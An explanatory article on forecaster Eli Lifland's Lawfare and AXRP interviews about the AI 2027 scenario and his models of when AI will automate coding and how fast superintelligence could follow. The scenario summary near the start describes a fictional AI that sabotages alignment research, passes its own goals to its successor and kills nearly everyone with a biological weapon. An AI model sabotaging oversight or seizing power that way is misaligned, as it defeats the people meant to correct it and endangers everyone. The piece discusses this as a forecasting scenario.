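# Eli Lifland's interviews on AI timelines after AI 2027

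## Which interviews has Lifland given, and what kind of forecast do they explain?

Eli Lifland is a forecaster who works on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI systems will reach given levels of ability and what will follow. He is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. The group's best-known work is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published on 3 April 2025. It is a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people at all intellectual work. Lifland was one of its five authors. When discussing it, he uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence to mean AI that is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

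Lifland had a record in general forecasting before AI 2027 appeared. He was a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, and he ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard when the scenario was published. According to MATS's short biography *Eli Lifland*, he also co-founded Sage, which builds forecasting tools. A leaderboard can only score questions that already have answers, so his rank is good evidence of careful judgement but weaker evidence that he can predict when an unprecedented event will happen.

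Lifland wrote the first draft of what became AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Later he, Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen worked on every part of the story, and towards the end Lifland concentrated on two of the numerical supplements, the timelines forecast and the takeoff forecast. Takeoff here means the period from full automation of coding to AGI or superintelligence. Romeo Dean wrote the supplements on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

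### The two interviews

Two long interviews with full transcripts cover the AI 2027 scenario and the reasoning behind it. The first is a Lawfare podcast episode from 15 April 2025, twelve days after the scenario's publication. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), law scholar Kevin Frazier interviews Kokotajlo and Lifland about how the authors made the scenario, why AI that writes code matters so much to it, and how people had reacted. In the second, AXRP's episode *50*, Daniel Filan questions Lifland alone for more than two and a half hours on subjects including trend extrapolation, takeoff, the goals of future AI systems, and what Lifland would now do differently.

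Filan published the AXRP episode on 3 August 2026 but recorded it months earlier, so the numbers Lifland gives are probably his views from the first half of 2026. Lifland mentions Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as a recent release. Filan gives 14 hours as the latest "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. Filan also says that he works at METR, but a note in the transcript explains that he has since left. Lifland says that his group is still deciding what to call its next scenario, while Filan's written introduction calls it AI 2040. That scenario has since appeared as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. Lifland warned during the recording that recent news might already have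 made his timelines a little shorter than the figures he was quoting.

### What happens in AI 2027

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a lead over its rivals. By early 2026 its AI systems make software research 1.5 times as fast as humans could alone, and in early 2027 they come close to automating coding entirely. China then steals a copy of the leading model. Over the rest of 2027 OpenBrain's systems improve themselves at an increasing rate until they reach superintelligence, but they have also acquired goals their makers did not intend. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research on alignment (the work of giving AI the goals its makers want), and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down, and the story has an ending for each outcome. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain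 does not slow down. The AI passes its own goals to its successor, robots build an industrial base that can run without people, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months rebuilding its AI in a safer form. This works, and a small committee of executives and officials then controls the most powerful technology on Earth. Both endings include a deal between the United States and China.

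### Detail against probability

On AXRP, Lifland said AI 2027 aimed to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. Every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of being entirely right, and many of the details in AI 2027 are much less likely than that.

The authors dealt with this by treating large and small claims differently. On the large ones, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they wrote down what they thought most likely. For smaller ones they forced themselves to pick something. The AI in the story comes to value for their own sake the things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power and resources; Lifland recalled giving that particular outcome perhaps 10% or 20%. Even the mass killing in the race ending is less likely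 than not, in his view, once a misaligned AI has taken over. He puts the chance that such an AI would kill all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive would cost it so little. (Many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote it.)

Details that are probably wrong are still worth including, partly because they expose bad reasoning. Kokotajlo told Frazier about workshops in which he and Lifland asked people to write out what they expected from the next couple of decades of AI. Several participants listed the advances they expected soon, skipped ahead fifteen years to superintelligence, and then realised that the gap made no sense given what they had already written, so they shortened their timelines. Detail also gives critics something definite to reject, and Lifland hoped that people would publish competing scenarios that everyone could later compare with events.

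Writing down the most likely outcome at every step can also leave out events that will probably happen at some point. On AXRP, Lifland supposed that some dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is about 52% (1 − 0.97^24). With five such events, independent of one another, the chance that none happens in two years is below 3%.

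The uneventful story is then almost certainly wrong, but it is still more probable than any other single story. A version in which exactly one of the five events happens, in one named month, has a probability of less than 0.1%. A scenario writer has to give up some accuracy about particulars to get the general character of the period right. Lifland said that his team tried to do this without working out exactly what it was optimising for, and that it probably included too few wild events. He noted that each wild event also makes the scenario easier to criticise, because critics can call it far-fetched and will probably be right about that one event.

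A detailed story is also hard to revise. When the work began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its competitors, so the authors gave OpenBrain a clear lead. By the time of publication the race looked closer, but changing the lead would have required revisions throughout the text, so they kept it. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and believes they could have predicted it from how computing power was spreading across companies.

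### Why 2027?

The date in the title also stayed the same after Kokotajlo's forecast changed. When the project started, his median year for AGI, the year by which he thought it 50% likely to have arrived, was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten. The authors kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031, though he too regarded 2027 as close to the most likely year.

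These positions are compatible because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give 8% to 2026, 16% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, and spread the remainder over later decades. The modal year is 2027, but the probabilities add up to only 49% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2030. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that roughly four in five of the futures the team could imagine would unfold more slowly. In November 2025, after repeated misunderstandings, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later. So a 2027 without AGI would count only mildly against Lifland, who had thought that outcome more likely than not.

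### Why two endings?

Filan asked why the forecast had two endings when its authors considered the race ending more likely. Lifland said a single, catastrophic ending might have made the team look more certain than it was. He also wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. The team finished the race ending first, then wrote the other from roughly the same premises.

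For a while, the writers tried to draft a version of that second branch in which humanity had much longer than two or three months to solve alignment, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it believable. In the ending they published, the company never becomes confident that its fix has worked, but it gets lucky. Lifland regards the failed attempts as some evidence that a long, safe slowdown is hard to arrange, though they may also reflect the limits of what a few writers could think of in the time they had.

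### War games and reviewers

Much of the scenario's material came from other people. Lifland told Frazier that the team had run about 30 war games, tabletop exercises in which participants play the American government, the leading company or the AI systems. (The scenario's page gives the number as about 25.) Some of the people who played the government had worked in government. The team also sent drafts to hundreds of people and received comments from more than a hundred, many with technical backgrounds. They held whiteboard sessions with experts on particular questions. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started over.

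This process is good at catching steps that no real government or company would take. It is much less useful for predicting dates, since nobody involved knows when AI will automate coding, and a story may not happen even if a hundred reviewers find it believable.

### Does the forecast have a scientific basis?

Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar complaint in the *New York Times*. He said he was all for projections, but that this one "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI was developing. Frazier read the remark aloud on Lawfare and asked Kokotajlo to respond.

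Kokotajlo asked whether anyone could point to anything remotely as good. He said his group writes concrete scenarios because hardly anyone else does. He invited sceptics to read the research on the website and send in objections, and mentioned prizes of a couple of thousand dollars for the best objections and alternative scenarios. He also said the leading companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, so the subject deserves attention however strange it sounds.

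This defence of writing scenarios seems fair to me-too critics and sceptics alike, but it mostly doesn't address Farhadi's question about evidence. Kokotajlo had given a better answer earlier in the interview, when he pointed to new tests, from METR among others, that set AI systems engineering problems lasting up to eight hours. Scores on these tests were rising every few months, and he used them to argue that a superhuman coder, an AI that does a company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff, could arrive as early as 2027. He conceded that the first system to master the tests would probably fall short of that standard.

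Alexander offers a different kind of support, Kokotajlo's track record. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a rougher scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he correctly predicted AI that reasons in written steps, American limits on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten also lists misses. Kokotajlo expected the export limits in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. The overall record is impressive for the method, but it covers only one earlier scenario, and a collaborator graded it.

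Lifland's account on AXRP of how AI 2027 was written slightly strengthens Farhadi's objection. The authors finished the forecast of computing power early and wrote the story to fit it. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Lifland said these later forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones but mainly explained reasoning that the authors had already used.

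### Reception, and what Lifland would concede

Before the scenario came out, Lifland made numerical predictions about its reception. Two weeks after its release, he told Frazier that views on Twitter were around the 70th or 75th percentile of his forecast. Looking back in his AXRP interview, he placed the overall response near the 90th. Praise from people who disagreed pleased him most, including Dean Ball, who rejected at least the speed of the takeoff but still found the scenario very valuable to read.

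Lifland regrets that the title contributed to a fixation on the date, which the team had not anticipated, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median. He still thinks many people moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI *could* come soon. He was also disappointed by the alternative scenarios people submitted, particularly given how many had read the original. This matters for the method because Kokotajlo's reply to Farhadi had relied on the hope that critics would respond with their own scenarios. The most useful criticism was of the numerical models. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, with finding real faults in the timelines forecast, though he rejects titotal's view that such exercises have little value.

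The largest gap concerns alignment, which the whole plot depends on. When Filan asked how the team had decided that alignment would go badly, Lifland said there might not be a very satisfying answer. At a whiteboard, they listed candidate goals, argued about them, and worked out what goals the AI would have at each point and why. The team's median view going in was that the AI would end up misaligned, and Lifland described himself as "generally confused" about the odds.

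He has since tried a very simple model for the next scenario. In this model, the probability of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, relative to what it would use to race ahead, and on how well its leaders make decisions. He can also picture a fuller simulation that would track an AI's goals step by step, along with what its developers learn from tests and how they respond. The simulation would need a core component that estimates which goals a given training process could produce and how strongly each intervention by the developers narrows them down. Nobody has built that component, and he doubts the simulation would be of much use without it.

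## How does he forecast when AI could take over coding?

Lifland forecasts the automation of coding first because it is the nearest step towards automating AI research and the easiest to measure. AI researchers work in a cycle: they choose an experiment, write the code for it, run it and interpret the result. Choosing and interpreting experiments takes what Lifland calls research taste, and most of the remaining work is programming. In the Lawfare episode by Frazier and colleagues, he explained how fast, cheap programming could help. Researchers now skip some valuable experiments because the code would take too long to write. They also lose runs to bugs, and sometimes discover afterwards that they tested the wrong thing. Kokotajlo added that the team had more evidence about coding than about any other milestone.

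When the team started writing in 2024, it had much less evidence. Kokotajlo believed that AI systems were already good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to keep making progress on a task with many steps by planning, noticing mistakes and changing approach. Companies had done little training aimed at this, so he thought that scaling it up by a few more factors of ten might be enough. METR's time horizons later gave the team a trend to extend. Lifland said on AXRP that working with this trend shortened his timelines.

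### What counts as taking over coding?

The 2025 forecast was for when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that can finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 agents at that speed for every human research engineer it has. The tasks include implementing experiments in any researcher's specialism, but not deciding which experiments to run.

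Lifland meant that a company would be just as happy with a superhuman coder as with 30 copies of every human coder it employs, each sped up 30 times, which gives 900 times the original amount of work. Filan had understood him to mean that 30 times as many AIs, each working 30 times faster, would have to match the existing human staff. That would be an easy standard, since each AI could be far worse than a person. The written definition is slightly stricter than the one Lifland gave in the interview, because it compares each agent's speed with the best engineer's, not the whole staff's. In one part of the 2025 forecast, Lifland himself mistakenly estimated how long AI would take to become 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper. He added a correction in December 2025 explaining that he should have used speed and number of copies.

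His group's later model uses a weaker milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI that can fully replace a company's human coders at their present number and speed. The humans in the comparison work without AI, and Lifland ignores the disruption that losing it would cause. People could still be useful after this point. He expects an AI that can replace every coder to be much better than them at most tasks, so research would already be considerably faster. Because the automated coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, a forecaster who gave the same year for it as they had for the superhuman coder would now expect slower progress than before.

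### From test results to a date

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, though for some tasks it estimates the time instead. It then gives the same tasks to an AI. Current systems succeed at nearly all tasks that take a person less than a minute, and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows 50% success, or 80% for a stricter measure. Lifland and Jurkovic also require the AI to finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

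The next step is to extend the trend. A straight line is "a great place for a forecast to start", according to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*. On METR's logarithmic graph, a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months over 2019–2025, but only about three and a half months from 2024 onwards. They settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2.5 and 9 months.

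Finally, the forecaster has to decide how long a horizon amounts to full coding automation. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time, while Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work if the times came from the best people. He raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, and because the people METR timed were competent but not always experts and were often new to the code. On problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code.

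Lifland gave more weight to another method, which depends less on that choice. It starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, and adds time for each remaining gap between those problems and the real job. For example, he allowed six months for AI to learn to work without automatic feedback, with a range from under one month to 45 months. The separate estimates are easier to debate, but they are still mostly guesses.

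### Why not use the calendar?

Extending a trend by date assumes the inputs to AI progress will keep growing as they have. Lifland doubts they will. If AGI does not come soon, investment, chip production and the companies' research staffs will have to grow more slowly within a few years. But AI that helps with research could make software improve faster.

He therefore plots the time horizon against the logarithm of *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Suppose the horizon doubles three times whenever effective compute grows tenfold. If that growth takes a year, the horizon doubles every four months. If investment slows and the same growth takes two years, the horizon doubles every eight months, even though the relationship between compute and the horizon hasn't changed. Growth is exponential in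 Lifland's sense if every doubling requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, and superexponential if each doubling requires a smaller factor than the last.

### Why might the doublings get easier?

In the 2025 model, Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth, in which the doublings get harder. He thought the curve should probably bend upwards, but he had little data to support this and other people disagreed. He now puts about 90% on superexponential growth, but that includes very gentle curves, such as ones where each doubling takes 99% as much progress as the one before.

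His main argument is that if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to make AI better than the best human at essentially every task, however long, then AI's time horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some stage. Such an AI would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which a quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes.

The weak point is the phrase "at some stage", because the curve could stay almost exponential until shortly before such an AI appears. Lifland finds such a sudden change implausible. He expects METR's success curves to flatten first, as AI systems improve most on the longest tasks, but he conceded that this does not seem to be happening yet.

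In a footnote to the 2025 forecast, he and Jurkovic had also doubted that horizons would ever become infinite. METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, so even a superhuman AI would have a finite horizon if it kept failing more often on longer tasks. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* expressed more confidence that horizons would become infinite. It argues that a superhuman AI's success rate would probably level off above 80%, or even rise with length, since longer tasks also come with more time and computing power.

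Filan was uneasy about what the human times measure, because METR takes them from people who finished the task. He imagined tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, but that take that person an hour. An AI that managed 30% of them would get a 50% horizon of less than an hour, despite doing far better than almost everyone. He added that AI and people find different things hard, so the result depends on which tasks METR includes. Lifland agreed that the definitions have odd consequences, but noted that few of METR's testers had failed. He prefers to imagine one suitable person who keeps working until the task is done. Filan's objections barely affect the claim about an AI that beats everyone at everything, but they make it harder to say what a horizon of several months or years would mean in practice.

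Lifland also thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. Short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge. An AI that can handle a century of work must already be good at planning and correcting itself, and any improvement in those skills helps with many steps of many tasks.

To estimate how much easier each doubling gets, he judged how hard various jumps would be without looking at what his answers implied for the model. His comparison of jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. His comparison of weeks with years implied about 30%. No simple curve matched both figures, so the group kept its original formula. It used a median of 8%, partly because 30% fitted past data badly.

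The physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), finds the argument about skills unconvincing, particularly for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples. There are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. An amateur with tutorials might get through a week-long job, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience. Which of them is right depends on whether AI can learn general project skills from short tasks, and the measurements do not yet show whether it can.

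### How much does the shape of the curve matter?

The table uses round numbers to illustrate how many months AI would take to reach various horizons, and is not Lifland's forecast. It is based on the 14-hour horizon that Filan quoted, a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and steady growth in effective compute. A working year is counted as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon | Constant doublings | Each 2% shorter | Each 10% shorter |
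|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 working years | 47 | 43 | 30 |
| 1,200 working years | 78 | 67 | 38 |
| Unlimited | never | 225 | 45 |

The last row comes from dividing the first doubling time by the fraction each doubling shrinks: 4.5 / 0.10 = 45 months. If the doublings shrink by only 1%, the horizon becomes infinite after 450 months, or more than 37 years. (These figures use the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long in METR's 2025 report, and using it would add roughly ten months to the finite dates in the constant column, and less in the others.)

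That division does not include the starting horizon, so, as titotal pointed out, the 2025 curve becomes infinite on the same date whether AI starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This resolves the paradox, but the date still depends heavily on how fast the doubling times shrink, which nobody has measured directly.

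Filan made a similar challenge on AXRP, asking whether he could put the infinite horizon in 2045 and have just as good a forecast if he had different intuitions that also fitted the past data. In the illustration, he could do this by making each doubling take 2% less time than the last, which would put the infinite horizon 225 months after spring 2026, at the beginning of 2045. Over the next seven doublings, the doubling time would fall only from 4.5 months to about 3.9. METR's estimates of the doubling time had differed by much more than that, so the data could hardly rule out his curve.

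But moving the *infinite* horizon to 2045 only delays the point when AI can do a year's work from 24 months to 30. To delay coding automation itself until 2045, each doubling would have to last about 21 months, three times METR's long-run figure, even with Lifland's ten-year requirement and constant doublings. Someone who expects such a late date needs a different reason, such as a severe slowdown in investment or a belief that METR's tasks are a poor guide to real programming.

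Others have shown that reasonable choices can lead to very different dates. In his critique, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique. The people who worked on the 2025 forecast also differed. Jurkovic's overall median for a superhuman coder was 2028, while forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, the FutureSearch forecasters described their view as close to other crowd forecasts.

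Lifland accepted Filan's point, calling the reliance on intuition an "unavoidable problem currently." He expects it to remain one until people find a trend where they can roughly agree on how to extend it, and agree on what level of it would count as an automated coder. He considers METR's trend the best so far on both counts, but still far from good enough.

### The mistake about research speed

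The 2025 model had a feedback loop in which better AI sped up the research that produced the next AI. Lifland measured this effect as uplift, or how many times faster research goes with AI than with people alone. If the uplift was 2x, the model made software progress twice as fast. He told Filan that this was wrong because it ignored diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. An AI with a million-fold uplift would transform research today, but it would achieve very little if algorithms were close to their limits.

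A simple example shows the size of the error. Suppose software improves by a fixed amount every time the total research ever done doubles, and that people alone, with growing staffs and budgets, double the total every year. AI then arrives and permanently doubles the rate of research relative to what people alone would do. Software improves twice as fast at first, but the total also grows faster, so each doubling takes more research and the pace gradually falls back to one doubling a year. The company ends up about a year ahead of where it would have been. The uplift from AI would have to keep rising for software to keep improving twice as fast.

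Lifland corrected this in May 2025 and credited Peter Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of that month's changes. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the better treatment of diminishing returns delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by 13 months in the time-horizon method and by eight months in the method based on RE-Bench. Another change allowed superexponential growth to begin later and made it more likely to begin as horizons lengthened, which added five months to the time-horizon forecast.

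### What did the authors accept from titotal?

By running the model backwards, titotal found a separate bug. He calculated that the model implied AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were adding only 3% to 30%. The bug was in how the code interpolated the uplift between its starting value of about 1.1 and Lifland's estimate of 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The authors had intended to interpolate only the part above 1, which represents the extra speed from AI. That would have given an uplift of 1.87 halfway through, but the code interpolated the whole number and gave 3.06. Correcting the bug would have moved the median by about nine months.

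The corrections, together with Johnson's points and a few small fixes by the team, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The errors were serious for a model that supported a scenario set in 2027, although a 30% chance is still high enough to take that year seriously. The team paid each critic $500.

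The team made other concessions. They had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training, and that adjusting for this would make growth look more superexponential. They dropped the argument after titotal showed that the adjustment would, if anything, make recent growth look slower. Lifland agreed that a graph the team had circulated as AI 2027's prediction did not represent the model's actual runs. The team also acknowledged problems with the RE-Bench method. The published forecast included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

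They kept their position on superexponential growth and now think that 45% was too low. They also rejected titotal's advice against basing life decisions on models so weakly supported. They argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school is already betting on when AGI will arrive, even if that person refuses to name a date. Titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and they agreed, but they want those plans to cover very early dates as well. The law school example is a good reason to make some estimate, but not to trust one curve over another that fits the same data.

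## How fast does he expect progress to go after coding is automated?

Even after AI can do all of a company's coding, people still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results, and the experiments still take time to run. Lifland told Frazier and colleagues that research has two main inputs, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. He expects a superhuman coder to speed up research mostly by getting more valuable experiments out of the same computing power.

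Software research would speed up much less than coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, and estimate that software research would then go about five times as fast. Companies currently spread their chips over many projects, partly because any one team would leave chips idle while it wrote code. With near-instant code, a company could lend most of its chips to its most important project. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess this would multiply the pace of research by 1.5 to 3. They multiply that by 1.2 to 2 for moving to smaller experiments, by 1.2 to 2 again for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and by 1.1 to 1.5 for experiments that test more at once. They then reduce the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share its blind spots. This gives 5.8, and they settle on 5.

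All of these factors are guesses, and the method itself may be unreliable. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended it to AI that could also match the best researchers' taste, they got an uplift of 417x. They thought this was too high and used 25x instead, based mainly on small surveys of AI researchers.

### The later milestones

A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) can do all AI research, including choosing experiments, at least as well as the best human researchers. The earlier 2025 definition also required it to be 30 times as fast as they are and to run in 30 times as many copies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which replaced the earlier timelines and takeoff models in December 2025, drops both requirements.

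The next milestone is the *superintelligent AI researcher* (SIAR), which is better than a company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher. The newer model measures the gap in standard deviations. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is 9 above it. No real company has anyone like that, so the definition uses a hypothetical pool of researchers from an unlimited number of parallel Earths.

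The other two milestones cover all cognitive work. Lifland's group calls the first *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is what he calls AGI. In the model, this AI could fully automate 95% of American remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. For superintelligence, Lifland applies the doubled gap to virtually all cognitive tasks, so the AI must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional.

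### The 2025 method

The takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 first estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next if they could not use the new AI in their research. Lifland calls this the *human-only* time. Dividing it by the uplift gives the time with AI's help. On AXRP he gave the example of a step that would take people three years. With an uplift of 5x, it would take 3 / 5 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

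He was quoting those figures from memory. The published forecast gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR. If it isn't, the median gap between them is four years of human-only research. Uplift rises from 5x to 25x during this step, so the simulated median is only 0.3 years. The table gives the medians for all three steps.

| Step | Human-only time | Uplift at start and end | Simulated time |
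|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years, if not already a SAR | 5x, 25x | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25x, 250x | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x, 2,000x | 0.16 years |

Using uplift as a simple multiplier was a mistake in the 2025 timelines model, but it makes sense here. The human-only times already account for improvements getting harder to find, and the uplift compares people and AI working on the same problem at the same stage.

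Lifland called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to even ask about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the estimates, and Lifland extrapolated to the later milestones. The 19 years from a SAR to a SIAR, for example, are based on the assumption that people need ten years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher, and five more to build a SAR. Those five years increase the total research done by half, from 10 years to 15. A SIAR is twice as far beyond a SAR as a SAR is beyond the median researcher, so the total has to grow by half two more times, to about 34 years, which is 19 more. If the step to a SAR took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years for the next step.

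The uncertainty grows with each step. For the last step, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to a million human-only years. The simulation starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027. Its median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Forecasters from FutureSearch expected the first two steps to be slower, with medians of 0.55 years and one year.

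The method also assumes that the company gets no more chips for training or experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. But leaving out new chips makes the slow outcomes too slow, because a company whose software progress stalled could still buy more computing power.

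### Why taste matters more than coding

The newer model includes growth in computing power and treats coding and research taste separately. Lifland recalled on AXRP that unlimited coding labour, with today's research taste and a fixed supply of computing power for experiments, would speed up progress around 15x. The speedup is limited because a company that can code anything instantly still cannot run more experiments or choose better ones.

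Taste has a limit too, but Lifland thinks it is much further away. In his model, taste that is five times better makes each unit of experiment compute worth five times as much. He therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come mostly from improvements in taste.

The model describes the resulting feedback loop with three quantities. *Research effort* is the amount of useful experimentation a company does per unit of time, adjusted for quality. *Research stock* is all the effort accumulated so far, and *software efficiency* is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. Two parameters connect them:

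- **M** is how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) research effort rises when software becomes ten times as efficient, because the better AI has better taste.
- **Beta** is how many orders of magnitude the research stock must grow to make software ten times as efficient.

Suppose a company has just made its software ten times as efficient and wants another tenfold gain. It now needs 10^beta times as much new research as it did last time, but it does research 10^M times as fast. The next gain therefore takes 10^(beta − M) times as long as the last one. If M is greater than beta, each gain takes less time than the one before. If M equals beta, software improves exponentially at a steady rate.

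With beta at 1 and M at 1.2, each tenfold gain takes about 0.63 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the first four take 2.3 years altogether, and in theory an infinite number would fit into 2.7 years. In practice, software would reach its physical limits first. With M at 0.8, each gain takes about 1.58 times as long as the last, and the first four take about nine years. These values are only for illustration, but they show that a modest difference in M can determine whether progress accelerates explosively or slows down.

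### How well does anyone know M and beta?

Lifland estimates M in two parts. One is the difference in taste between the median and the best researchers at AI companies, which he gets mainly from surveys. In the 2025 forecast, eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the authors, estimated how much research would speed up if everyone were as good as the best person rather than the median one. Their median answer was a factor of 6.25, of which better choice of experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25.

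The other part is how quickly AI moves through the human range of taste as it becomes more capable. Lifland estimates this from how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields. This is weak evidence, since judging experiments may not resemble those fields. He said that almost nobody had studied the question directly, at least in public, and suggested testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments.

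Some evidence of that kind has since arrived. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research had led Lifland to raise both parts of his estimate. He raised the difference between median and best researchers from 3.7x to 4x, and the rate of improvement by about a tenth. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers, but taste also includes setting the direction of a whole research programme, which is much harder to check.

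Lifland estimates beta, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, by starting the simulation in the 2010s and choosing the value that reproduces the progress since then. This is better than borrowing a number from another industry, but it assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the same rate after AI takes over the research.

With Lifland's median parameters in December 2025, better taste alone did not produce an explosion. Each doubling of uplift took 20% longer than the last, whereas in the 2025 takeoff model each took about 30% less time than the last. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. In 38% of the simulations, though, the doublings got faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the earlier model.

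### Two years, with a long tail

On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence. His 80th percentile was ten years or a bit more, which leaves about a one in five chance that it takes longer. He considers slow takeoffs plausible but less urgent, because people would have time to respond.

Lifland expects faster progress than his model predicts. In December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than better software does, but they might make a substantial difference within even a year. He also expects companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs less computing power.

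These are reasonable adjustments, but the change from 43% to 60% is a judgement about processes nobody has modelled here. The August 2026 update, by contrast, made very fast takeoffs less likely. It added the time companies must spend training a new AI before they can benefit from new algorithms, which the model had previously left out.

### Why don't his medians add up?

On AXRP, Lifland gave median dates of about 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for TED-AI, but a median of about 1.25 years for the time between them. He explained that these medians do not simply add because both the wait for an automated coder and the time after it have long tails.

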